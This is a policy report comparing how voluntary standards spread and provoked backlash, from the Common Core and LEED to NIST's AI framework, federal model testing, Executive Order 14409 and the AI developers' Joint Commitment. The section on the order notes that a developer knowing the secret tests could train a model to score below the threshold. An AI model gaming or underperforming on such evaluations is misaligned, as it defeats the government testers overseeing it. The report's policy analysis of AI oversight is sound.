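NIST's cybersecurity framework is the case most similar to its AI framework. Both describe outcomes and leave the methods to the user. President Obama ordered NIST to lead the cybersecurity work in February 2013. NIST published the framework a year later, and Congress wrote the agency's role into law in December 2014. Version 1.1, from 2018, had five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), divided into 23 categories and 108 subcategories. Version 2.0, released in February 2024, added a sixth function, govern.

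At first, companies got no reward for using the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. In 2017 President Trump required federal agencies to adopt it. Ohio later gave companies that follow it, or another recognised framework, a defence in lawsuits over data breaches. The Pentagon's contracts require suppliers to meet a related set of NIST security requirements.

No one knows how many companies use the framework. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has looked into this repeatedly. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) covers 16 sectors, such as banking and energy, each with a federal agency in charge of helping to protect it. The agencies had determined adoption in three sectors and begun to do so in four. In the other nine they had taken no steps. Even the three successes are shaky:

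- **Defence.** About 95% of the relevant contracts contained a clause requiring the related NIST security requirements. A clause shows what a supplier promised, and the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that the department did not consistently track whether suppliers kept the promise.
- **Government.** In May 2018, a year after the president's order, 71 of 96 federal agencies were at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework. Each agency could choose its own way of adopting it, according to FedScoop's *Agencies need to better track adoption of cyber framework in critical infrastructure*.
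- **Water.** The Environmental Protection Agency counted 146 of 264 eligible utilities as adopters. GAO also describes 146 utilities as having asked for and received a voluntary assessment, so the figure may count volunteers for a check-up more than users of the framework.

The other evidence is weaker. In a poll of 145 experts from 77 energy companies, 71% reported using the framework, alone or with another model. A survey of small technology businesses drew 100 responses, 63 of them from users, though each sector it was meant to cover contains thousands of businesses. People had downloaded the framework about 1.6 million times by October 2021, but downloading it is free and doesn't commit anyone to using it.

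In 2018 GAO listed four mundane reasons companies did not use the framework: a lack of resources, a lack of skills, other rules that got in the way, and other priorities. A company with these reasons could ignore the framework and had no need to campaign against it. In terms of the earlier model, companies lost nothing by refusing the framework or by leaving it.

Several other things helped the framework avoid a political backlash. NIST drew it from existing industry standards and practices, so many companies would have recognised much of it. It was largely invisible to the public. It was compulsory only for federal agencies, which can comply slowly but can hardly organise against the president. A Democratic president commissioned the framework and a Republican one extended it, which made it hard for either party to attack.

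Companies can ignore the voluntary cybersecurity standard, so a decade with little backlash is weak evidence of how they would react to a standard they couldn't ignore. The Pentagon has since created a programme to certify suppliers' security before it awards them contracts. Suppliers' reactions to that programme would be better evidence of the risk of backlash.

### Green building rules and private developers

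Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED) is a rating system for buildings, run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. Builders earn points for measures ranging from installing bicycle racks to cleaning up polluted land, and enough points earn a certificate at one of four levels. Fees are about $2,500, and extra design work and paperwork add roughly $30,000 for a typical project. LEED is voluntary for most private builders, but by 2013 many governments required or rewarded it in public buildings. Mother Jones' *Why Are Some States Trying to Ban LEED Green Building Standards?* (2013) counted 34 states that did so.

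Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, examined whether a city's green rules that applied only to its own buildings also changed what private developers built. Cities with such rules were already larger, richer and greener than others, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Using data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008, Simcoe and Toffel matched cities with a policy to cities without one by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of environmental taste. This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without. The two groups were also similar in income, education and solar installations, which the researchers had not used for matching.

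Each year that a city had its policy was associated with 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED than in the matched cities, so a city with a three-year-old policy would have had about six more than expected. The average total over the eight years was 7.4 buildings. Simcoe and Toffel describe the yearly gain as a 30% increase. These cities also gained about nine more LEED-accredited professionals a year, such as architects and contractors, though that estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

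The effect reached neighbouring cities too. Simcoe and Toffel compared 80 cities that had no green building policy but bordered a city with one to 291 matched cities elsewhere. The neighbours gained 0.15 private registrations a year, or 12% of their average total. Favouritism in handing out permits is an unlikely explanation, because officials in these cities had no such policy of their own.

A stricter test compared the same cities before and after their policies began. It again found an effect in the neighbouring cities, but the positive estimate for the 26 policy cities was not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the study, summarised in NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, LEED spread nearly twice as fast in cities with a policy. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

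Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock. Developers were reluctant to build to LEED until local architects knew the standard, and architects were reluctant to learn it until developers wanted it. A city's orders for its own LEED buildings gave architects a reason to learn it. If the policies had worked mainly by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in greener cities, but it was not. The researchers also looked at policies in distant cities, which should affect local developers only by increasing the number of accredited professionals nearby. They found that more professionals led to more private registrations.

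They warn against applying the result where governments buy little, where adopters gain little directly, or where the standard is already mature. Governments account for about a quarter of American spending on building maintenance and repair, and LEED-certified buildings rent for 3 to 5% more than uncertified ones. AI frameworks are as new as LEED was at the time of the study, but it is unclear whether customers would pay a similar premium to a company that follows one.

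### How LEED's purchasing rules made enemies

LEED gave credit for wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council and none for wood certified under two rival schemes that American growers used more. This hardly mattered to growers while few people used LEED, but once states required it for public buildings, the rule could cost them sales. Mississippi's state forester said that LEED "discriminates against 97 percent of Mississippi's forests", according to the trade magazine Construction & Demolition Recycling.

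Maine had required LEED for new or expanded state buildings before Governor Paul LePage ordered the state to accept the rival certificates, according to *Governor LePage Undermines Maine’s Green-Building Economy, Sets Back Sustainable Forestry* by NRDC, an environmental group that opposed the change. Governor Nathan Deal of Georgia copied the wording. His order required building standards to recognise all three forestry schemes equally, which ruled LEED out for state projects but not for school districts, BuildingGreen reported. By June 2013 Alabama, Mississippi and South Carolina had taken similar steps, according to the Associated Press's *Alabama lumber producers protest "green" construction* (2013).

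Plastics makers joined the campaign because a planned revision of LEED would have rewarded builders for avoiding some of their materials. An industry coalition asked Congress to put similar restrictions on federal buildings. Lane Burt, the Green Building Council's policy director, told Mother Jones that companies had threatened to have governments "take LEED away" unless the council changed the standard or gave them more points.

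This is the clearest case in which the reward itself led to the backlash. The timber growers sold materials to adopters rather than adopting LEED themselves, and public purchasing rules cost them business that a purely private certificate would have put at less risk. The better the rules worked, the more the growers stood to lose, and Mother Jones found that the objections had grown along with LEED's prominence. The case fits Patashnik's prediction that opposition will come from organised groups that lose money. The backlash also took very little public anger, since most of the restrictions came from governors' orders and one came from an amendment to a spending bill.

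The campaign's aims were narrow. The restrictions applied to state buildings, so private developers could keep using LEED. The companies also remained members of the Green Building Council and voted on changes to the standard while lobbying against it. Many of them wanted LEED to accept their products more than they wanted it to disappear.

LEED, the green building standard, survived opposition. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports on 2022 workshops that looked to older standards for lessons about AI, where participants discussed why LEED had succeeded. An AI framework could provoke similar opposition if a government accepted only one certificate. Fewer suppliers would have a reason to fight a rule that let them prove the same practices in several ways.

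### Paying hospitals to keep electronic records

The HITECH Act, part of the 2009 stimulus law, paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records. It provided $27 billion, according to AONL (2017), an association of nursing leaders, or about six times as much as Race to the Top. HITECH paid any eligible hospital that met its terms, which included putting the records to "meaningful use", whereas a state could rewrite its laws for Race to the Top and win nothing. Hospitals that failed to make meaningful use of the records later lost some of their Medicare payments.

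Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard compared 4,268 hospitals that could claim the money for adopting electronic records with 851 that could not, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, from 2008 to 2015. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports the comparison, and the figures come from the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

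| Hospitals | Yearly rise in adoption before payments | Yearly rise after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 7.8 percentage points a year that the payments may have caused. Over five years that would be about 39 of every 100 eligible hospitals, a very large effect for a voluntary programme. Adler-Milstein, Furukawa and colleagues, in *Early Results From the Hospital Electronic Health Record Incentive Programs*, had earlier raised the risk that the money would only reward hospitals that already had such systems. Some of it surely did, but the later comparison suggests that much of it led other hospitals to adopt them.

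The ineligible hospitals are an imperfect comparison. They treat different patients, and almost none were adopting electronic records even before the payments. Software companies also had a strong incentive to design their products for hospitals with money to spend, which would make the effect look larger than it was. But if the programme made electronic records cheaper or more normal for everyone, it also caused some of the rise among ineligible hospitals, and the estimate is too low.

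Doctors then complained about hours of typing, screens full of boxes that the programme required them to fill, and systems that could not exchange records with other local hospitals. Adler-Milstein accepted that the spending might "not feel like money well spent right now" (Medical Xpress, 2017), but thought it would in a decade. Jha wrote on Twitter that the hard part would be using the records to improve care, according to Fierce Healthcare.

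The doctors' complaints resemble those of the teachers who supported the Common Core but called for more time and lighter consequences. Medical associations pressed the government for fewer requirements and later deadlines, and they won some of both. In 2018 the agency that runs Medicare renamed the programme "Promoting Interoperability" to stress the exchange of records. Hospitals kept using electronic records even after most of the money had gone. They had little reason to return to paper, which would have meant a second upheaval.

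HITECH therefore counts against the view that federal money caused the Common Core revolt. Both programmes began under the same president and the same law, and HITECH spent far more. It also placed a daily burden on doctors, an influential profession, and patients could see them typing. Yet no label like "Obamacore" caught on. Electronic records had supporters in both parties, although Adler-Milstein, quoted by HealthExec, overstated this in describing the act as having passed with strong bipartisan support. The stimulus law that contained it won only three Republican votes in Congress.

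One difference is that the money went directly to hospitals and doctors. State legislatures had adopted nothing they could later repeal, so angry doctors had to complain to a federal agency, which could adjust the rules. Parents also had a long tradition of local control over schools to defend, while few patients feel the same way about how hospitals keep their records.

### Science standards without a federal reward

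The Next Generation Science Standards (NGSS) are the closest comparison to a Common Core without federal money. Achieve managed the writing, 26 states were lead partners, and the standards followed a framework from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. The final version came out in April 2013, the same month the Republican National Committee condemned the Common Core.

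Before the Next Generation Science Standards were released, Achieve's Stephen Pruitt told Education Week (2013) that "there is no carrot of Race to the Top," and he expected states to adopt the standards more slowly as a result. Nine months after publication, only eight of the 26 lead states had adopted them, according to *Common Science Standards Slow to Catch On in States* (Loewus 2014). By contrast, thirty states had adopted the Common Core within two months.

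Twenty states and the District of Columbia have adopted the Next Generation Science Standards (NGSS). OpenSciEd's *Have all 50 states adopted NGSS?* counts 44 states, including those 20, whose standards show the influence of the NGSS or the framework behind them. The other 24 mostly wrote their own versions, and states with more Republican legislators were more likely to do so. It isn't always clear which states belong in this group. *The rejection of the NGSS in Georgia* (Brkich, Gallard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Georgia rejected the standards and wrote its own, but some counts treat Georgia's version as based on the NGSS.

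Without a reward, 20 states adopted the science standards in full, compared with 45 for the Common Core. These numbers match the invented model of adoption by coincidence. The gap is probably a poor estimate of the money's effect, because the science standards arrived during the revolt against the Common Core. Education Week (2015) reported that many states were too busy training teachers, preparing for new tests and dealing with that revolt to consider new science standards. Some districts in states that had not adopted the standards went ahead with them on their own.

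The slower route also gave states more freedom. *For states, by states*, a study of 18 state education agencies, describes an approach meant to leave each state wide discretion over whether and how to change its science teaching. A state could use most of the standards' content without a national label from the start, whereas many Common Core states had to remove the label later, under attack.

There were still disputes, mostly about evolution and climate change:

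- West Virginia adopted a version that it had altered to reflect doubt about climate change, and similar objections held up adoption in Wyoming.
- Iowa adopted the standards unanimously in 2015. During a later revision, "biological evolution" became "biological change over time" and "climate change" became "climate trends", according to the National Center for Science Education's *Iowa adopts a worsened set of science standards*. The board approved the revised standards in May 2025, after restoring some of what an earlier draft had cut, as the centre explains in *Disappointing, and Mysterious, Revisions to Iowa’s State Science Standards*.
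- Colorado, whose standards are essentially the NGSS, voted in August 2025 to strengthen their treatment of climate change, but the board weakened the proposed changes first, according to the National Center for Science Education's *Climate change disappointingly revised in Colorado's science standards*.

The centre campaigns for the teaching of evolution and climate science, so its judgement of the changes is partisan, but the changes in wording are easy to check. Iowa kept the standards and altered the words that some people disliked. This is the reverse of the Common Core pattern, in which states often dropped the name but kept much of the content.

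Such disputes can arise without a common standard, as they have in Florida, which never adopted the NGSS and whose own science standards date from 2008. Teachers say the proposed replacements barely mention evolution and climate change (Blad, 2026, *Florida's 'Anti-Ideology' Science Standards Downplay Evolution, Climate Change*). The state board expected to vote on them in December 2026 (Waagmeester, 2026, *New K-12 science curriculum scrutinized; December vote by Board of Ed expected*).

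None of the 20 states that adopted the science standards in full has formally dropped them, but this may be chance. Arold and Shakeel count four departures among the 45 states that adopted the Common Core. If science adopters had been just as likely to leave, there would be a 16% chance that none of them did. Abt Associates counted eight Common Core departures, which would lower the chance to about 2%, but a count that loose might also treat Iowa's rewording as a departure from the science standards.

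Online discussion of the two sets of standards also differed. Rosenberg (2021), in *What do people think about the NGSS*, found about nine positive tweets for each negative one about the science standards, with teachers especially positive. *Decoding Sentiment Signals* (2025), which covers almost two million tweets from 2011 to 2023, traces the hostility to the Common Core to politically motivated posts from a wide mix of people and organisations. Most people who tweeted about the science standards worked in science education, so the positive tweets are better evidence that outsiders hadn't joined the conversation than that they approved.

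The science standards had organised critics as well. The National Association of Scholars' *NAS Report Exposes the Failings of the NGSS* calls them a failed experiment and notes that the Thomas B. Fordham Institute gave them a C. The same institute had rated the Common Core above most states' standards. By Fordham's grades, the Common Core was better than the science standards, yet it met a larger revolt, so quality is a poor explanation for the difference in backlash.

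The science standards lacked both the Common Core's federal reward and its tests. Federal law required science tests in only three grades, compared with yearly tests in reading and mathematics from grades three to eight, and states had less reason to judge teachers by the results. Either difference could explain the calmer response, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the money from that of the tests.

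### The five standards side by side

| Standard | Incentive | Visibility | Burdened group | Opponents | Durability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Core | Federal contest, then waivers | High, through homework and tests | Teachers and pupils | Conservative activists, then many teachers and parents | Most states kept a version, often under a new name |
| Cybersecurity framework | None at first, then a federal order, contract terms and state legal defences | Very low | Security staff and federal agencies | Almost none | Survives, with a sixth function added in 2024; level of use unknown |
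| LEED | Rules for public buildings | Moderate, through plaques in lobbies | Builders and excluded suppliers | Timber and plastics industries | Name and wide use survive; five states restricted it by 2013 |
| Electronic health records | $27 billion in payments, then penalties | Moderate, in the consulting room | Doctors and hospital staff | Medical associations seeking lighter terms | Records survive; the programme has a new name |
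| Science standards | None | Moderate in class, with fewer tests | Science teachers | Critics of evolution and climate teaching | No full adopter has left; some wording is weaker |

The size of the reward did not predict the size of the backlash in these cases. Hospitals received the largest payments and no popular backlash followed, while the history standards of the 1990s met one without offering any reward. Rewards are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a backlash, although they could still make one more likely.

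The size and visibility of the burden fit the record better. The Common Core reached millions of families through their children's homework, while the cybersecurity framework mainly reached people who already worked on security. But this can't be the whole explanation, because doctors also bore a heavy and visible burden. Whether people could get a standard changed also seems to matter. Doctors could bargain with a federal agency and timber companies could vote in the Green Building Council, and both groups mostly asked for changes. Parents who disliked the Common Core had no similar channel, since the text was finished before most of them heard of it. They went to their legislatures instead, where the obvious request was repeal.

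AI frameworks currently look most like the cybersecurity framework. They come from the same agency, the public barely notices them, and companies can usually ignore them. Different incentives could change that. A purchasing rule that shut out some suppliers would put them in a position like the timber growers', and heavy paperwork for a whole profession would produce complaints more like the doctors'. Neither would necessarily lead voters to revolt.

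### How far five cases can go

The five standards differ in reward, visibility, burden, subject and the opponents' access to power, and with so few cases almost any of these differences could be made to explain the outcomes. Three of the four comparison standards came with government rewards, and none of those three met a popular revolt. Even if they were a random sample, this would be weak evidence that such revolts are rare. If 63% of rewarded standards provoked a revolt, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none among three.

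The four standards compared with the Common Core are not a random sample, since all are well known and still in use. Cybersecurity and LEED were also among the five cases chosen for Narayanan and colleagues' workshops, partly because cybersecurity shares many of AI's difficulties. A standard that governments promoted for a few years and everyone then abandoned would be hard to find and unlikely to be included, so the comparison probably makes standards look more durable than they are.

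The cases also influenced one another. States that had just fought over the Common Core may have written their own science standards to avoid a second fight, which would partly explain why the science standards met less opposition. People who write later standards, including AI frameworks, can learn the same lesson, so the Common Core may be a poor guide to how those standards will be received.

How successful a standard appears also depends on when it is studied. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) notes that many studies of how policies spread cover only a single point in time. In 2012, the Common Core looked like the most successful set of school standards in American history. In January 2014, the science standards looked like a disappointment, and the campaign against LEED was still recent. Iowa's board adopted its science standards without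 controversy but argued over their wording ten years later.

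## The record of NIST's AI framework and the federal agreements with AI developers

Apart from its purchasing memoranda, the US government has offered little reward for following its AI standards. NIST pays nobody to use its framework, and the White House has announced no grants or legal protection for developers that join its agreements. The record of the framework and the agreements shows how much adoption persuasion can achieve alone, and whether a standard can run into political trouble even when no one is paid to adopt it.

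### How many organisations use the framework

No one keeps a register of companies that use the NIST framework, and a company can follow it without telling anybody. The best figures come from two surveys that describe their methods. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey, conducted with the consultancy McKinsey, that asked business leaders what had influenced their organisation's decisions about responsible AI. It covered many industries and regions, though not China. In 2025, 33% named the NIST framework and 36% named ISO/IEC 42001. More named European law, with 43% citing the AI Act and 60% the General Data Protection Regulation. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 were new options that year, so the survey can't show whether their influence is growing.

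Influence is also much weaker than adoption. In the same survey, 21% of organisations named the US president's executive order on AI as an influence, two percentage points more than the year before, although President Trump had revoked President Biden's order in January 2025. Some respondents may have been thinking of Trump's own orders, and others may have chosen an option that sounded familiar.

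Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) asked whether organisations had taught their development teams about particular laws and standards. It collected 351 responses between February and May 2025, 91% of them from organisations that operate in the United States. The analysis left out 35 respondents whose organisations had no interest in generative AI. Of the rest, 30% said their organisations had taught teams about the NIST framework, the highest share for any law or standard on the list. Among technical leaders, the share was 40%. Among small companies, it was about 14% for most of the major standards.

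The 30% figure is probably too high for American companies in general. Gradient Flow found its respondents through newsletters, industry partners and online advertising, and one of the newsletters belonged to the survey's sponsor, Pacific AI. People who read newsletters about AI are more likely than most to have come across the framework. Training also differs from use, since a trained team might ignore the framework, or a compliance department might apply it without training the developers.

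More organisations do some of what the framework recommends than train their developers on it. In Gradient Flow's survey, 48% monitored their AI systems in use and 54% had a plan for responding to AI incidents. Companies monitored software long before NIST wrote about AI, so this can't be credited to the framework. Yes-or-no questions also can't show how thorough the monitoring and plans are. But counting only the organisations that say they use the framework would miss many that do similar things without naming one.

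The reasons for doing less are mostly practical. In Stanford HAI's figures, 59% of organisations named gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle to responsible AI measures, 48% named a lack of money or other resources, and only 26% named resistance within the organisation. In Gradient Flow's survey, the most common obstacle was pressure to release products quickly, which 45% of respondents mentioned. GAO heard about similar obstacles to using the cybersecurity framework. As with that framework, companies probably neglect the AI framework rather than fight it.

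Much larger figures for the NIST framework's use circulate online. One claim, which has no traceable source, is that 40–60% of Fortune 500 companies have adopted it. An anonymous web page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, says that 78% of large enterprises cite the framework when introducing AI, but it gives no source.

Company disclosures make such numbers hard to believe. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) found that 45% of companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies, had an AI policy of any kind or a clear description of one. Only 28% disclosed both a policy and board oversight of AI. Companies can use NIST's framework without disclosing it, so the share using it could be higher than 45%. Still, if most of the Fortune 500 followed the framework, many of them would be leaving it undisclosed while 65% of American investors ask all companies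 to disclose how their boards oversee AI.

### The framework under two presidents

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, built on the NIST framework. It directed NIST to write a companion document on generative AI and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The framework remained in place because it did not depend on the order. NIST had published it nine months before Biden signed, under a law that Congress passed in 2020.

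In its AI Action Plan, the new administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. More than sixteen months later, NIST still describes the revised version as in progress.

How much the revision changes will depend on how NIST interprets that instruction. The framework's summary mentions the environment, sustainability and inclusive growth only in passing, and NIST could delete those sentences without changing what users do. Fairness is harder to remove. One of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI is that a system is fair, "with harmful biases managed" in the summary's wording. That characteristic is why the hospital in the earlier example compared the model's errors between groups of patients. NIST will keep that comparison if it treats it as a test of accuracy, but could remove it if it treats it as a matter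 of diversity and inclusion, in which case the hospital would lose the step that found the problem.

The White House is trying to alter a standard after its release, which at least partly meets the broad definition of backlash. But there is no sign of a public campaign behind the effort, and the administration did not ask NIST to withdraw the framework. The closest precedent is Iowa, where officials kept the science standards and changed the words they disliked. No federal money forced anyone to use NIST's framework, and NIST had received no complaint that it did, so a standard can evidently become a political target over its vocabulary alone.

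NIST has continued to extend the framework. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a version for operators of critical infrastructure, which will point them to specific practices to consider when they use AI. This suggests that the administration does not see the whole framework as an outdated policy of the previous administration.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The federal body that tests AI models has had more difficulty than the framework. The Biden administration set it up within NIST in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for making the tests public.

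In 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name and changing its mission. Liu describes a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. Safety here includes whether a model's aims match human values, while security is mainly about protecting systems from threats such as cyberattacks. After Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence", the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

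Unlike the framework, the institute began without a law of its own, so a new administration could rename and redirect it without asking Congress. After its first change of name, to CAISI, it continued its main activity, testing models before release with companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI. But it stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

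ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job in April, within days of starting. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

The same story cites two anonymous former government officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits an earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

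Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make these decisions. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. So far no one has produced a finding that the White House changed, but the centre has stopped publishing, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing one.

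OpenAI has asked policymakers to give more money and support to the centre, which tests OpenAI's models. This fits the theory that a policy creates its own defenders. A developer may find that a federal test reassures customers, or may prefer a small, cooperative tester to the regulator that might replace it.

The move also has a political drawback that the centre's supporters may underestimate. Like NIST's framework, the testing body was hard to associate with one president while it was a low-profile office in the Commerce Department. A centre that answers to the White House will look like Trump's, and polls suggest that most Democrats already have little confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

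### How Executive Order 14409 works

Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an earlier draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate models. The 90-day figure deserves some caution because it comes from a trade publication's description of the draft.

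Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May, saying that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". AI companies had argued that mandatory tests would slow them down and help Chinese competitors who faced nothing similar. They also feared a precedent for government control over what they could release. This lobbying was not a backlash, because the government had not yet adopted anything, but it suggests that companies willing to accept a voluntary review will oppose a compulsory one.

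Trump signed a narrower order in private on 2 June. The text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how capable AI models are in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
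2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government must protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early access is meant to help them strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

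The 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, which could be well before the public gets it. They are also a maximum, so a developer could give the government three days and still comply with the order. A developer that gave it none would face no penalty.

The order does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for a new model. That clause stops officials from using this part of the order as the legal basis for a licensing system. Liu describes it as explicitly forbidding such requirements, which overstates its scope. Congress could still create a licensing system, and a later president could look for authority elsewhere.

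The Congressional Research Service points out that a developer that takes part may get closer cooperation from the security agencies but may also face more probing questions about its model's design and training data. Fear of a government order may be a stronger motive than this modest reward, because the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. If companies join a voluntary review mainly to avoid a similar order, their participation is little evidence of how well persuasion works.

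The service also notes that the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. The order provides no new money for any of this work.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September. The order doesn't require publication, and there are good reasons to keep some details secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score below the threshold. But without the framework, outsiders could not tell what a participating company had agreed to do or what would happen if the review found a serious danger.

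NIST's role has shrunk too. It developed its own framework through public workshops and comment, whereas under this order its director is one of several officials whom the security agencies and the Treasury consult. Secrecy may delay opposition, since people can't campaign against text they haven't read, but it can also increase suspicion later. Many parents first heard of the Common Core after their state had adopted it, which helped opponents present it as imposed without their knowledge, even though the text was public.

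### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

By September 2026, AI models had caused a series of cybersecurity incidents, and some developers were calling for a slower pace of development. On 29 September Trump met the heads of several AI companies at the White House. Six companies then signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the AI division of SpaceX. Microsoft, which had been testing models with the federal centre, was not among them.

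Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises the agreement's four points. Companies promise to use internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the staff in charge enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promise outside evaluation and an independent committee of the board to review reports on the controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The White House announced no way to enforce it and, as of early November, had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

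The September agreement had no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
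| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A meeting at which independent board members check compliance (a goal only) | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the agreement easier to check, at least for a company that names its auditor. But they mostly concern preparation. A company can keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, and the audit has no deadline. The board meeting is only an aim. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so two companies with very different controls could both comply.

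Hiring an auditor is also less informative than it sounds. For ISO/IEC 42001, a separate standard governs the auditors, including how long an audit should take. The December list has no comparable rules for auditors, and the company being audited chooses and pays the firm that does the work. Companies normally choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work under detailed rules and can lose their licences.

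### Whether the agreements are a workable start

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the Joint Commitment "is a start". Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no conflict between innovation and safety and said the developers were "moving together as one". Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argued that their models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. All three may be right, but they have an interest in avoiding stricter rules.

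A stronger argument for voluntary rules is that they are quicker to write and easier to change than laws, which Liu accepts despite wanting binding law in the end. A law that Congress wrote in 2024 about the hacking abilities of AI models, for example, might already be out of date. Voluntary rules can also involve the people who must follow them in the drafting, which gives those people less reason to fight the result. This fits the experiments in which workers did not resent controls they had imposed on themselves.

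Trump's point about complexity is weaker. The agreement relies on outside auditors, and the federal centre has been testing models for years, so outsiders must be able to learn something useful about the models. A shortage of expertise would be a reason to give the centre more than $10 million.

Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects the whole approach. Duball quotes Pascal's view that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. The race is the most serious difficulty for a voluntary pledge. Suppose two companies plan to release models in March, and both find a fault that would take six weeks to fix. Neither loses much if both wait, but a company that waits alone may lose customers to the other. An agreement can help both wait, but without a penalty each still gains by going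 first, and a company that never signed gains most.

Critics had similarly called Executive Order 14409 toothless, while some in the industry thought it a sensible first attempt. Liu takes a position between the two, arguing that voluntary rules can prepare the way for law, but that treating them as permanent would lead to a decade of promises with no accountability.

Zuckerberg and Liu say they agree that the voluntary stage should not be the last. But the supporters' case is in trouble, because it is hard to call this stage a start if the people in charge don't intend to take the next step. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier report by the House's own AI task force had been "rendered obsolete".

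Courts may provide some of the missing enforcement. Duball reports that lawyers have brought a class action against OpenAI in California over a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argue that the AI's autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If a company promised controls and then did not build them, plaintiffs might use the promise against it, though no court seems to have tested this with the Joint Commitment.

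### Three bills in Congress

Voluntary agreements may delay mandates, in which case politicians would cite them as a reason not to legislate, or they may prepare the way for mandates, in which case later bills would make their methods compulsory. On 4 December 2026, Congress had before it three major proposals, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by the AI policy publication Transformer. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

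| Bill | Put forward by | What sets it apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways |

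The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The Congressional Research Service mentions another proposal, a 2025 bill called the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require evaluations of some models before deployment.

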